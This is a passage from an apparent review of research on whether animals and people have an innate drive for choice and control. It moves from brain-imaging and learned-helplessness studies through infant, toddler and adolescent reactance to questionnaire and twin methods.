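Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, distinguish freedom that is good for an animal in itself from freedom that is good because it leads to food, shelter or company. They point out that wild animals are less free than people imagine, since rivals confine them to territories, where they often follow the same tracks at the same hours. A large territory may just be the area an animal needs to find enough food. Some carnivores that range widely in the wild still develop repetitive movements in captivity when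 zoos meet their other needs, so space seems to matter to them. But an animal could need space without needing choice, and Browning and Veit think that only comparing the welfare of wild and captive animals can show how much freedom itself matters.

### Liking options or resisting control

Most of this evidence concerns a preference for having options. Catania's pigeons showed which route they preferred, but the experiment did not take away an option they already had. An animal could prefer two keys to one and still not mind losing one.

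The animal studies rule out language and ideology as the source of these preferences, but they do not rule out learning. Goldsmith's hens were about three and a half years old and had already taken part in another experiment. Perdue and colleagues' monkeys were between 4 and 19 years old and had long experience of picking from menus. All of these animals had years to learn that choosing is beneficial.

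Even monkeys with an innate love of choice would have had to learn what each icon did before they could show a preference, so the slow appearance of these monkeys' preference is not evidence of learning in this sense.

Researchers could look for something like reactance by letting one group of monkeys order their own tasks for some weeks and then imposing each monkey's usual order on it. A second group would have the computer's order from the start. If monkeys in the first group became agitated, refused to work or kept trying to get the menu back, and the others did not, it would suggest that they minded losing the choice, since their tasks and food would be unchanged. They might still just be frustrated at losing something they expected, so researchers would also need to take away some other small pleasure and compare the reactions. Englund and Cronin list the effects of removing an established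 choice among the questions that still need study, partly because animals in human care are likely to experience such a loss.

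## Brain studies of choice and controllability

Behaviour alone often can't show whether an animal enjoys choosing or just expects something better to follow, so some researchers have studied the brain, concentrating on two regions. The striatum helps animals learn which actions bring rewards, and its lower part, the ventral striatum, becomes active when they expect a reward. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, helps people judge what things are worth and regulate their emotions.

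### People choosing in a scanner

Most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood as a sign of activity in each part of the brain. Leotti and colleagues describe an early example, a 2004 study by Tricomi and colleagues in which people responded to a signal and then received money, but could choose their response only some of the time. When they had a choice, the same reward activated the striatum more, and they felt they had more control over the money.

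In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) tested whether people value a choice before they know its outcome. Cues showed participants whether they were about to choose. Shoval and colleagues point out that trials with and without a choice paid the same. Participants liked the cues that signalled a choice more than the others, and these cues increased activity in the ventral striatum.

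Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019) thought this task did not clearly separate the anticipation of a choice from the reward that followed. For *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning and Its Relationship to Mood*, they added a pause of varying length before the reward and scanned 122 adults, half of them over 62. In each of 66 rounds, a cue told participants whether they or a computer would pick between a yellow card and a blue one. The yellow card won 100 points 80 per cent of the time, and the blue card 20 per cent.

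Cues for a choice activated the putamen, a part of the striatum, more than the other cues. The difference was smaller in participants with more symptoms of depression, although none had ever been diagnosed with it. Afterwards, 93 per cent said they preferred to choose. Areas that help to prepare actions, such as the cerebellum, were also more active after cues for a choice. Someone about to choose has to start thinking about which card is better, so some of the activity may reflect preparation rather than pleasure.

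The computer copied each participant's earlier picks to keep the winnings similar, but the typical participant still won only about 62 per cent as many points in the computer's rounds as in her own. Romaniuk and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but anyone who noticed the difference still had a good reason to like the cue that signalled a choice.

*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* divides perceived control into the opportunity to choose, the effect of one's actions on outcomes, and the rate of reward. Romaniuk's task mixed the opportunity to choose with the rate of reward. Other studies looked more directly at the effect of people's actions. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* describes a study in which the striatum was more active when people succeeded through an informed choice than through luck. *Anticipating control over aversive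 stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that healthy adults showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum when they expected to control unpleasant sounds. Control therefore seems to engage these regions even when people have nothing to win.

A behavioural study suggests that control may matter more than choice. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, had students play a game in which they charged weapons by tapping a key. Choosing between two weapons motivated the students when the choice affected how hard they had to work, but not by itself when both weapons needed the same effort. Equal-effort choices became motivating too once students associated them with choices that affected effort. These results fit the idea that people learn to like choice because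 it usually gives them control. They fit less well with the finding by Patall and colleagues that trivial choices, such as picking an icon, often increase people's interest in a task.

### Money activates the striatum too

Leotti and colleagues argue that if choosing activates the brain's reward regions, choice may be inherently rewarding. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions…*, Leotti adds that it makes sense for people to have evolved this way, because nobody would take on a challenge without believing they could affect the result.

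But these regions also respond to things people have learned to value. The striatum responds to money, and a related area in the midbrain responds when people are told they answered correctly, which means nothing to someone who hasn't learned what the question was.

Activity in a reward region is not enough to show that people have an innate preference for choice. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues cite an imaging study in which passively keeping a default option engaged the same region as winning money. By the same reasoning, that result would show that people also have an innate preference for leaving things as they are.

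Leotti and colleagues also point out that the network includes evolutionarily old parts of the brain. But old regions can also support learned preferences. For example, they describe neurons in the monkey striatum that respond to the expected value of a particular action, such as choosing the option on the left, and a monkey has to learn that value.

### Learned helplessness

Experiments on animals can show more than scans of people, because researchers can switch parts of an animal's brain on or off and see what changes. The best-known research of this kind began by accident at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Researchers gave dogs shocks they could not avoid. When the dogs later received shocks in a different box, they failed to escape, although they only had to jump over a low barrier.

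Martin Seligman and Steven Maier suspected that the dogs' lack of control was to blame. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how they tested this in 1967 with three groups of dogs. Dogs in the escapable group could end each shock by pressing a panel. The experimenters paired each of them with a dog in the inescapable group, whose shocks started and stopped at the same moments regardless of what it did. The third group received no shocks. When the experimenters later put all the dogs in the box with the barrier, those from the inescapable group failed to learn to escape, while the others learned well. Since the paired dogs had received identical shocks, the shocks alone could not explain the difference.

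Seligman and Maier defined control by comparing the chance of an outcome if the animal does something with the chance of the same outcome if it doesn't. If a shock ends within five seconds 90 per cent of the time when a dog presses the panel, and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the dog has control. Its partner has no control because the two probabilities are equal.

They argued that the dogs in the inescapable group learned this, expected it to remain true and so stopped trying. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) concluded that uncontrollable events seemed to affect motivation, thinking and emotion. Other researchers soon tested people with inescapable noise and unsolvable anagrams.

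But the theory left some facts unexplained. The passivity usually wore off within two or three days, which is odd if the animals had learned that they were generally powerless. Inescapable shocks also disturbed animals' sleep and made them eat less, and it is not obvious why expecting to fail would do that.

### How the theory turned around

Maier's laboratory later gave rats tail shocks, which some of the rats could end by turning a wheel. Inescapable shocks strongly activated neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster in the brainstem that releases the chemical messenger serotonin. The neurons then stayed oversensitive for a few days, about as long as the passivity lasted. Blocking these neurons prevented the passivity, and activating them without shocks made rats behave as if they had received inescapable ones.

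The signals that excited this nucleus were equally strong whether or not a rat could end the shocks. Its activity differed because the medial prefrontal cortex inhibited it only when the rat had control. When researchers silenced this part of the cortex, rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. When researchers activated it in rats that could not end the shocks, the rats later escaped well.

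In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory of learned helplessness was backwards. Passivity is an animal's unlearned, default response to prolonged stress. Animals instead learn that they have control, and when the medial prefrontal cortex detects that control, it suppresses the passivity.

### A detector that has to learn

Rats have to learn that turning a wheel will stop a shock, but they seem to have built-in circuitry that can detect such a connection and calm the brainstem in response. Experience also changes this circuitry. Rats that had been able to end shocks were better protected a week later from the effects of both inescapable shocks and defeat by another rat. In rats that had this experience in adolescence, the protection lasted at least 56 days. When researchers stopped the medial prefrontal cortex from making new proteins after the first experience, this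 lasting protection did not develop.

An animal could have a built-in detector of control without having a drive to seek control. These experiments show how control helps a rat under severe stress, but not whether a comfortable rat would give up food to get it. In Byrnes's division of the brain, the raphe nucleus belongs to the part that contains the innate drives, but it responds to shocks rather than to a loss of control. The detection happens in the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the part that learns.

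Control also protects rats less generally than we would expect if it were a basic need. Leotti and colleagues write that perceived control reduces the release of stress hormones, but in Maier's rats these hormones rose just as much when the rats could end the shocks as when they could not. Control also failed to protect the females, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as the males. The females seemed to turn it out of habit, whereas the males kept track of what turning it did. When researchers made the females rely less on habit, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues suggest that a different task might have the same effect.

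The new theory also raises a question about Wortman and Brehm's idea that people stop fighting a loss of control once they have learned to expect failure. If people respond to stress as rats do, prolonged stress could make them passive even if they haven't learned to expect failure. But a few unsolvable puzzles are much less stressful than a long series of shocks, so people who give up on puzzles may well have learned that trying is useless.

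### Agency and dopamine

In *Sense of agency and decision making*, Ashby (2026) presents a theory of how control could make rewards more valuable. The theory involves agency, the sense that one controls one's actions and their consequences, and dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Only about half of these neurons are active at any time because another brain region, the ventral pallidum, keeps the rest silent.

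According to the theory, a stronger sense of agency makes part of the hippocampus excite the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum. The accumbens then inhibits the ventral pallidum, which allows more dopamine neurons to fire. Suppose 50 of 100 neurons are active and a pleasant surprise makes each of them send two extra signals, for a total of 100. If agency raises the number of active neurons to 70, the same surprise produces 140 extra signals.

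Ashby predicts that agency will make gains feel more valuable but have little effect on losses, because dopamine seems to matter less in decisions about losses. People with more agency should then take more risks. In Ashby's example, a coin toss wins someone $79 or loses her $48. If the gain is worth 50 to her and the loss −50, the bet has an average value of zero. More agency changes these values to 69 and −53, which raises the average to 8, so she takes the bet. Ashby also expects agency to make people more willing to wait for a larger reward, unless their dopamine is already very high.

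Some of the evidence fits. In rats, stimulating the relevant part of the hippocampus increases the number of active dopamine neurons, although the experimenters used a drug and did not change how much control the rats had. In a study of people, participants preferred cues they had picked to cues a computer had picked when they were trying to win money, but had no preference when they were trying to avoid losses. People also take more risks in a balloon-inflating game when the balloon grows as soon as they press the button than when it grows half a second later.

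In some experiments on patience, some participants could stop a loud noise or get more time for a task, but only at a substantial cost. Almost nobody did, so nearly everyone worked under the same conditions. But those who had the option were later more willing to wait for a larger reward. Having an option may therefore change behaviour even when people don't use it, although turning down relief because of its cost could also have put them in a patient frame of mind.

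Ashby relies heavily on studies in which people rate some objects, choose between two of them and then rate them again. People usually rate the object they chose more highly than before, but not one that the experimenter assigned to them. Choosing may be only partly responsible for this difference. First ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two toasters the same score may already prefer one slightly. She will tend to choose that one and rate it higher the second time, even if choosing it did not change her preference. An assigned toaster's rating would not tend to rise in this way, because the experimenter does not assign it according to her preference. Existing preferences less easily explain why the effect of choosing was larger in people with a gene variant that makes dopamine more effective, but links between single genes and behaviour have often failed to replicate.

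The most direct test of Ashby's theory would compare dopamine responses to chosen and assigned outcomes, but Ashby knows of no study that has done this. Romaniuk and colleagues found more activity in the substantia nigra, another midbrain area with many dopamine neurons, after outcomes that people had chosen. But their fMRI scans measured blood oxygen rather than dopamine, and Ashby's theory is about a neighbouring area.

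Even if the theory is right, it may not describe a drive for autonomy. Ashby's "agency" depends on how well people can predict the effects of their actions, and someone who willingly follows orders can predict them well. The circuit might also make rewards feel better without making control a reward in itself. People would then learn to seek control because they enjoy the things they get through it more, so the preference for control would be learned even though the mechanism behind it is innate.

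The theory also doesn't explain reactance. It predicts that people who lose agency will have less dopamine and less motivation, but reactance makes people fight back. The theory fits the later stage, when people give up, much better.

### Scanning people whose options someone restricts

Brain researchers have done little work on reactance itself. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* found that people reported similar reactance to fair and unfair restrictions, but their heart rates responded differently, so physical measurements can reveal differences that questionnaires miss.

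Rudorf, Schmelz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Individual Differences in Control-Averse Behavior*, scanned 51 students in Switzerland as they divided money with strangers. Each student played 16 rounds, each with a different stranger. There were five possible splits, from 99 units for the student and 1 for the stranger to 80 units each. The stranger ruled out the most selfish split in half of the rounds and left all five open in the rest.

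Few students wanted the most selfish split. On a scale from 1 (most selfish) to 5 (equal), their free choices averaged 4.34. But when the stranger ruled out the most selfish split, the average fell to 3.50, and 41 of the 51 students became less generous. They seem to have resented losing an option they hardly used, though the stranger's demand may also have given some of them an excuse to keep more money.

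The restriction increased activity in the inferior parietal lobule, an area towards the back of the brain that helps to redirect attention. How strongly a student resisted was related to how closely activity in the right lobule tracked activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control, but not to the size of the increase. Students' feelings about the strangers' motives explained 51 per cent of the differences in resistance, and adding this brain measure raised the figure to 60 per cent. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because Rudorf and colleagues found the measure by searching the brain for connections related to resistance and then tested it on the same students.

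Students resisted most when they felt the stranger distrusted them or when they could not understand why the stranger had made the demand. These feelings predicted resistance better than anger or the wish to use their remaining freedom did. If people mainly resent being distrusted, this could help explain why participants in the lottery experiments by Freundt and colleagues paid less to avoid a coin toss, which involves no distrust, than to avoid another person's decision.

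## Infants, toddlers and adolescents

Young infants have had only weeks or months to learn that making choices benefits them, while adults and laboratory monkeys have had years. Infants also cannot understand what people tell them about freedom. If they already object to losing control, nobody can have taught them to value it.

### Babies pulling strings

*Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants* (Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan, 1990) reports a study of 80 infants aged 2, 4, 6 and 8 months. For 48 of them, pulling a string attached to one arm briefly turned on pictures and music. The other 32 had no control over the pictures and music. *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy* (Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis) describes these 32 as a yoked control group, meaning they received the same stimulation as the others regardless of what they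 did, like the paired dogs in the helplessness experiments.

The infants who had control showed more interest and joy while learning. The experimenters then cut the link, so that pulling the string did nothing. These infants showed more anger than the comparison group, and they tended to look angry while pulling.

The comparison infants had enjoyed the pictures and music too, so missing them doesn't explain the difference. But the infants in control had learned to expect a reward when they pulled, so they may have been angry about the missing reward rather than the lost control. Leotti and colleagues cite a better test, a 2003 study by Sullivan and Lewis. In that study, four-month-olds became upset even though the rewards kept coming, because the rewards no longer depended on what they did.

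Frustration at a broken expectation could still explain the baby's reaction. Suppose a light switch stops working and the light starts going on and off by itself. Anyone in the room would be annoyed, even if the light was on for as many minutes as before, because flicking the switch no longer does what it used to. To be annoyed in the same way, a baby only has to notice that pulling predicts music and dislike it when something good doesn't come when she expects it.

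Other animals react to broken expectations too. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of a century of research, describes a task in which an animal runs down one runway to a reward and then down a second runway to another. It runs faster down the second runway when the first reward is unexpectedly missing than when it is unexpectedly present. Running faster can't bring back the first reward, so a disappointed animal may become more vigorous even when it has no lost freedom to restore.

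To separate the two explanations, experimenters could teach some infants that pulling a string brings music and others that music follows a flashing light. They would then play as much music as before, but no longer link it to the string or the light. Both groups should be equally upset if infants mind only the broken expectation, but the infants who had pulled the string should be more upset if infants also mind losing control.

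The infants' expressions don't fit reactance perfectly either. *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* (Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler, 2026) treats anger as a sign that an infant is still trying to get something back, and sadness as a sign that she is giving up. Infants of four to six months show signs of sadness when a reward they used to control starts to arrive at random. *Anger, sad, and blended expressions to contingency disruption in young infants* (Sullivan, 2018) found that random rewards and stopped rewards differed in how much sadness they produced, and that anger and sadness rose and fell separately. So the infants may be showing an early form of both responses to a loss of control in Wortman and Brehm's theory, fighting it and giving up.

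Reading emotions from babies' faces is also risky. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have largely abandoned the idea that each expression reveals a distinct emotion, and young infants' negative expressions vary little with the situation. If infants want the music back, their pulling may be better evidence of it than their faces.

Infants don't always respond more vigorously when an action stops working. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* reports an experiment in which infants did not make more sounds when imitation of their sounds stopped. They may have needed more time to get used to the imitation, since 20 minutes of responsive attention was enough to produce a burst of sounds in earlier research.

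### Babies who can't move

If infants had an innate dislike of restriction itself, they should object when someone holds them still. Leotti and colleagues use the stress of restrained rodents as evidence for a need for control, but young human infants tolerate restraint surprisingly well. According to Sullivan and colleagues, swaddling tends to calm them. When someone holds their arms, infants of four or five months often look interested, perhaps because they think it is a game. They also struggle and look angry, but this is not their first or most typical reaction. Anger at restraint increases significantly only once infants can move around on their own.

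This timing fits Brehm's theory, because a baby who can't crawl loses little freedom when an adult holds her in place. But a baby who can crawl also has more places she wants to go, so she may just be angry that she can't get to one of them.

The *gahvora*, Tajikistan's traditional cradle, restricts movement far more than swaddling does. It binds a baby's limbs, torso and head, and three-month-olds spend 18 to 22 hours a day in it. In *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026) tested 26 of these infants while they were out of the cradle. The researchers tied a ribbon to one ankle and, after three minutes, connected it to an overhead mobile so that kicking moved the mobile. They disconnected it nine minutes later.

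The infants learned to kick more with the leg connected by a ribbon to the mobile, and 14 of the 26 were kicking at least one and a half times as often as at the start. When the ribbon no longer moved the mobile, they whimpered, fussed and cried much more. Yet Karasik and colleagues found no evidence that infants struggle against the bindings in their cradles, where they stay calm and fairly quiet.

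These babies had spent most of their lives unable to move anything with their legs, so they can't have needed months of free kicking to learn to care about the mobile. Nine minutes of control were apparently enough to make them mind losing it, even though they had not fought the cradle during months of restriction. Both facts make sense if infants resist losing what they have come to expect.

However, there was no comparison group that lay on the floor for 15 minutes without controlling a mobile, so some of the fussing may have come from tiredness. Karasik and colleagues think this unlikely because the fussing rose suddenly, but infants may also become bored suddenly. The infants may have been calm in the cradle because tight wrapping soothes them, regardless of what they expected. They also had some practice at controlling things, because their mothers responded when they cried.

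### Toys that two-year-olds can't reach

In 1977 Sharon Brehm and Marsha Weinraub tested reactance in two-year-olds. Each child came with their mother into a room with two equally attractive toys, one next to a transparent plastic barrier and the other behind it. The barrier was about a foot high for some children, who could reach over it, and about two feet high for others, who had to walk round it to get the toy behind it.

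Boys touched a toy behind a low barrier about as quickly as one they could pick up freely. When the barrier was high, they touched the toy behind it about three times as quickly as the other toy. Girls did not show this preference.

The boys' behaviour looks like reactance, but a tall transparent sheet may also make the toy behind it more interesting, and walking round an obstacle can be fun. The difference between boys and girls counts against the idea that the experiment revealed an innate drive that everyone shares. Parents may already have treated boys and girls differently by the age of two, the sexes may differ innately, or the difference may be a fluke. There seems to be no published replication with children of this age that would settle which explanation is right.

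A later experiment with American first- and sixth-graders isolated the loss of choice more carefully. The children ranked ten objects. The experimenters then led half of them to expect a choice between the objects they had ranked third and fourth, and the other half to expect only to be given one of the two. Every child received the third-ranked object, so they all got the better of the two, but only half lost a choice they had expected. When the children ranked the objects again, only the boys behaved as reactance theory predicts. The two age groups did not differ. The boys' results are hard to explain by disappointment with the object, though they could still have been disappointed that a promised activity didn't happen.

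Other experiments suggest that the appeal of forbidden things does change with age. Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance* describes a 1974 study in which children ranked five toys, and an experimenter then told them they could play with all of them except the one they had ranked third. When the children ranked the toys again about three minutes later, preschoolers liked the forbidden toy less than before, while fourth-graders liked it more.

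If reactance were innate and fully developed by the age of two, preschoolers should have liked the toy more as well. But the strength of a ban also affects how much children like a forbidden toy. In 1963 Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith forbade 22 children of about four to play with a toy they liked. After a mild warning, 8 children liked the toy less and 4 liked it more. After a severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more. Aronson and Carlsmith thought that children who obeyed a mild warning had little reason to do so, and therefore persuaded themselves that they hadn't much wanted the toy. The preschoolers in the 1974 study may have done the same, since the experimenter banned the toy without giving a reason or making a threat.

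Food bans can also increase desire. In the randomised trial *Do not eat the red food!*, children wanted a snack more after an adult prohibited it, while children without a ban wanted it as much as before. The snack made up a larger share of what the children with the ban ate, although they didn't eat significantly more of it. Scarcity may explain part of this effect, because preschoolers are also more interested in things when there are fewer of them.

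### Why toddlers say no

Toddlers resist their parents far more often than they resist plastic barriers. Sullivan and colleagues place the first tantrums and the first deliberate use of "no" at about 12 to 18 months. By 18 to 24 months, tantrums are common among middle-class children in Western countries. In Michael Potegal and Richard Davidson's survey of American parents, 87 per cent of children aged 18 to 24 months had tantrums, as did 91 per cent of those aged 30 to 36 months and 59 per cent of those aged 42 to 48 months.

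Tantrums are only a rough guide to defiance. A child may scream on the supermarket floor because her mother won't let her choose, or because she is tired and wants chocolate. In the second case, she would probably stop if her mother gave her chocolate, even if her mother picked it.

Children also still want to resist after the tantrums fade. When Leon Kuczynski and Grazyna Kochanska followed children from toddlerhood to age five, open defiance became less common and negotiation became more common. A five-year-old who asks to finish her drawing before tidying up wants much the same thing as a two-year-old who throws the crayons.

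Defiance in toddlers can go with healthy development. In 2007 Theodore Dix and three colleagues reported on 119 mothers and their children, aged 14 to 27 months. Children defied their mothers more when the mothers were supportive and had few symptoms of depression. These children also complied more willingly, so they seem to have been more inclined to act on what they wanted, whether that meant agreeing or refusing.

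This could mean that toddlers have a drive for autonomy that appears when they feel secure. But children of supportive mothers may also have learned that saying no often works and is safe. A depressed mother may be too tired to respond to her child's objections, and the child may stop making them. Not all defiance is healthy, since frequent and angry defiance can be a sign of later behaviour problems.

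Battles of will are also less common in some places than in others. In a 2003 study, Christine Mosier and Barbara Rogoff observed 16 families in a Mayan town in Guatemala and 16 middle-class families in Salt Lake City. Each family had a toddler of 14 to 20 months and another child of three to five years. When both children wanted the same object, the American mothers usually treated them as equals and tried to get them to share or take turns. The Mayan mothers and siblings generally let the toddler have it, because they thought toddlers were too young to understand such rules.

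Toddlers have less to fight about if nobody contests what they want, so a lack of battles doesn't mean they lack a drive for autonomy. But it does count against the idea that every child must go through the "terrible twos", however adults behave. To learn more, researchers would have to observe how these toddlers react on the rare occasions when someone overrules them. Reactance theory predicts strong protests, because the toddlers are used to getting their way.

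The simplest learning explanation, that insisting becomes a habit when it succeeds, doesn't fit the older Mayan children. Presumably they had also got their way as toddlers, so they should have insisted more than the American children, but they gave things up more willingly. They may have learned from the adults around them that people respect one another's wishes and that toddlers come first. The study covered 32 families and looked at conflicts over objects rather than orders, so it can't show how these children would respond to a bossy adult.

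### What teenagers think is their own business

Adolescents can explain what they are objecting to, which toddlers mostly can't. The psychologist Judith Smetana has interviewed teenagers and their parents since the 1980s about what parents may set rules on. Teenagers generally accept that parents can forbid them to hit a brother, expect them to be polite to guests or stop them from driving after drinking. They are much less willing to accept rules about clothes, music and friends, which they consider personal.

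Most of the arguments are therefore about which matters are personal. A parent who tells a 14-year-old to clean his room may think she is enforcing a basic household standard, while he thinks it is his room and nobody else has to look at it. Both may agree that parents set household standards and that he decides personal matters. Smetana's findings suggest that teenagers are defending their control over what they consider personal, rather than resisting authority in general, and that they try to extend that control as they get older.

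The age at which teenagers expect to make their own decisions varies between societies. Shirley Feldman and Doreen Rosenthal asked teenagers when they expected to be able to do various things without their parents' approval. Teenagers in Hong Kong gave later ages than those in Australia and the United States. Teenagers from Chinese families in the two Western countries gave earlier ages than those in Hong Kong, but later ones than their classmates. Since the Chinese families in Hong Kong and the West shared much of their ancestry, the difference between their children's answers suggests that teenagers learn at least part of what they expect from the society around them.

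Andrew Fuligni surveyed nearly 1,000 American adolescents from Mexican, Chinese, Filipino and European backgrounds. The groups differed in how much authority they thought parents should have, but reported similar amounts of conflict with their parents. Teenagers who expect less freedom may have less reason to argue when their parents refuse it.

### Puberty, the brain or a new place in society

Teenagers' bodies, brains and social positions all change within a few years, so researchers struggle to tell which change makes teenagers want more autonomy. Puberty is the easiest to study separately, because children of the same age can be at very different stages of it. In 1988 Laurence Steinberg reported that physically more mature children were more distant from their parents than less mature children of the same age.

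Puberty doesn't seem to make families argue more often. Brett Laursen, Katherine Coy and Andrew Collins pooled many studies in 1998 and found that arguments became less frequent from early to late adolescence, although they became more heated between early and middle adolescence. Adolescents further into puberty also had more heated arguments, but not more frequent ones. Hormones may therefore make disputes feel worse without creating a new desire for freedom.

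Dogs are a useful comparison with human adolescents because they go through puberty without knowing about the privileges of adulthood. In 2020 Lucy Asher and colleagues reported that adolescent dogs of eight months were less likely to sit when their carer told them to than they had been at five months, but were no less obedient to a stranger. Puberty might therefore produce some defiance towards caregivers in particular. However, the dogs may have been testing their bond with the carer or may have been distracted, and neither is the same as wanting to decide for themselves.

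Changes in the brain are a less convincing explanation. According to an influential theory, adolescents take risks because brain systems that respond to reward become more sensitive before those that support self-control mature. This may help explain why a teenager drives too fast, but not why she objects when her father chooses her coat. Risk-taking can also lead to arguments about freedom when neither side cares about freedom itself. For example, a teenager who wants to go to a dangerous party needs her parents' permission.

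Social position better explains what teenagers demand. Schools and laws give them more responsibility each year, and they can see what other teenagers are allowed to do. Christopher Daddis found that adolescents who thought their friends had more freedom wanted more themselves. They may learn from their friends which freedoms to expect, and so which to resent losing. Teenagers who already want more freedom may also pay more attention to friends who have it.

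Puberty probably affects how strongly teenagers react to restrictions, while their society and friends largely determine which freedoms they claim and when. Controlling parents may also provoke some of the rebellion they are trying to prevent.

### How much each age could have learned

The infant studies are evidence against the idea that people learn to want control from their culture. Infants fuss when they lose control of a mobile even in Tajikistan, where almost every family uses a restrictive cradle.

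Learning from experience is much harder to rule out, because a baby can learn within minutes that her kicks move a mobile. By the age of two she has used her hands, her legs and the word "no" thousands of times to get what she wants. Testing younger infants would reduce this problem but not remove it. Karasik and colleagues cite evidence that babies begin to detect the effects of their own movements before birth, and an infant young enough to have learned nothing about control would be unable to notice losing it.

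The order in which children start to object to restrictions may be more informative than the age at which they start. They seem to defend each freedom after they discover it, as Brehm's theory requires. They object to restraint more once they can move around, and to help with feeding once they can feed themselves. Teenagers start to claim authority over their friendships when they begin to spend more time away from home. If a drive for autonomy switched on at a certain age, we would expect children to start objecting to many kinds of restriction at about the same time, whether or not they had the relevant ability. Their objections could reflect an innate tendency or just frustration at losing something useful.

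Tajik families could help researchers test this because they tie children into a cradle, the *gahvora*, during the first two years of life. Researchers could record when each child learns to crawl and when the child starts to protest about being tied in. If protests closely followed crawling, whether it came early or late, that would suggest that children object to the cradle because they have discovered what they can do outside it. If protests instead began at the same age whether or not children could crawl, that would be better evidence for a dislike of restriction that matures by itself.

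## Questionnaires and twin studies of individual differences

Some toddlers resist being dressed, while others calmly let their parents dress them, and adults differ similarly. Psychologists measure these differences with questionnaires and compare twins to estimate how much of the variation is associated with genetic differences.

### Two questionnaires

Brehm thought of reactance as a temporary state, but later researchers also treated it as a trait, a person's general tendency to enter that state. They most often measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which Hong and Page published in 1989. People rate how much they agree with 14 statements, or 11 in a shorter version. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists the item "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me."

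The Desirability of Control Scale, which Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published in 1979, has 20 items about how much people want to control the events in their lives, including whether they prefer a job that gives them a lot of control over what they do and when. Someone can score high on this scale without being especially reactant. For example, a careful traveller may book her train seat months ahead but not mind that she can't smoke on board.

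Both scales are fairly reliable. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. The Desirability of Control Scale scored 0.80 for consistency between its items and 0.75 when people took it twice. According to *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation*, the whole Hong scale scored about 0.80 for consistency in two Australian studies. Hong divided the scale into four parts, covering anger at restricted choice, resistance to rules, resistance to influence and resistance to advice. In an American sample, these parts scored only 0.48 to 0.63.

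### One trait or four

Researchers disagree about whether the four parts measure different things. *The factorial structure of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale* compares 12 earlier proposals, using answers from 624 Finnish parents and 518 Finns recruited through Facebook. A single-trait model fitted best in both groups, but only after the researchers dropped several items. Even then, the model met the usual standard on only one of four measures of fit among the parents. In a separate analysis of nearly all the items, a single trait accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

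Small changes in wording also affected the results. In the first Finnish translation, the item "I resist the attempts of others to influence me" became a statement about being able to resist. Answers to it then correlated only weakly with answers to the other items, probably because a person can be good at resisting influence without being annoyed by it.

If people have a single drive for autonomy, those who hate rules should also tend to hate advice, and the Finnish results fit this. But irritability would produce the same pattern, because many of the items are about getting angry or annoyed, and an irritable person would agree with most of them.

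### What high scorers do

The Finns with high reactance scores were less agreeable and less conscientious than the others. Earlier studies described such people as aggressive, dominant and quick to take offence. A large multinational study found that they were more opposed to vaccination.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing questionnaires with other questionnaires. In *Desire for Control and Conformity to a Perceived Norm*, Burger (1987) instead tested whether people who want more control conform less. In his first experiment, 71 students read an editorial arguing that college athletes should not have to meet academic requirements. Half also read that most students in a survey agreed. Among students with a low desire for control, average agreement was 23.7 points with the survey and 18.5 without it. Among those with a high desire for control, it was 16.4 with the survey and 20.8 without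 it. Burger suggested that the lower agreement was reactance, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself.

In the second experiment, 40 students rated unfunny cartoons on a scale from 1 to 100. Some rated them alone and others after hearing three of Burger's assistants, who posed as students, call them quite funny. Students with a low desire for control gave average ratings of 44 alone and 73 after hearing the assistants. Those with a high desire for control gave 49 and 62, so they seem to have conformed less, but they did not defy the group by giving lower ratings. A third experiment replicated the result and showed that the mere presence of other people did not explain it.

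These scores are therefore related to how people behave under social pressure, although similar questionnaires hardly predicted how much people would pay to choose in the lottery experiments by Freundt and colleagues. Burger also reports that people with a high desire for control are more prone to learned helplessness, perhaps because losing control matters more to them.

### From twins to heritability

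None of this shows why some people score higher than others. Twin studies help because identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes may be the reason.

Let h² be the heritability of a trait and c² the share of the differences between people that comes from surroundings that twins have in common, such as their parents' income. In the simplest model, the correlation between identical twins is h² + c², because they share all their genes and these surroundings. The correlation between fraternal twins is ½h² + c². Subtracting the second correlation from the first leaves ½h², so doubling the difference gives the heritability:

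h² = 2(r of identical twins − r of fraternal twins)

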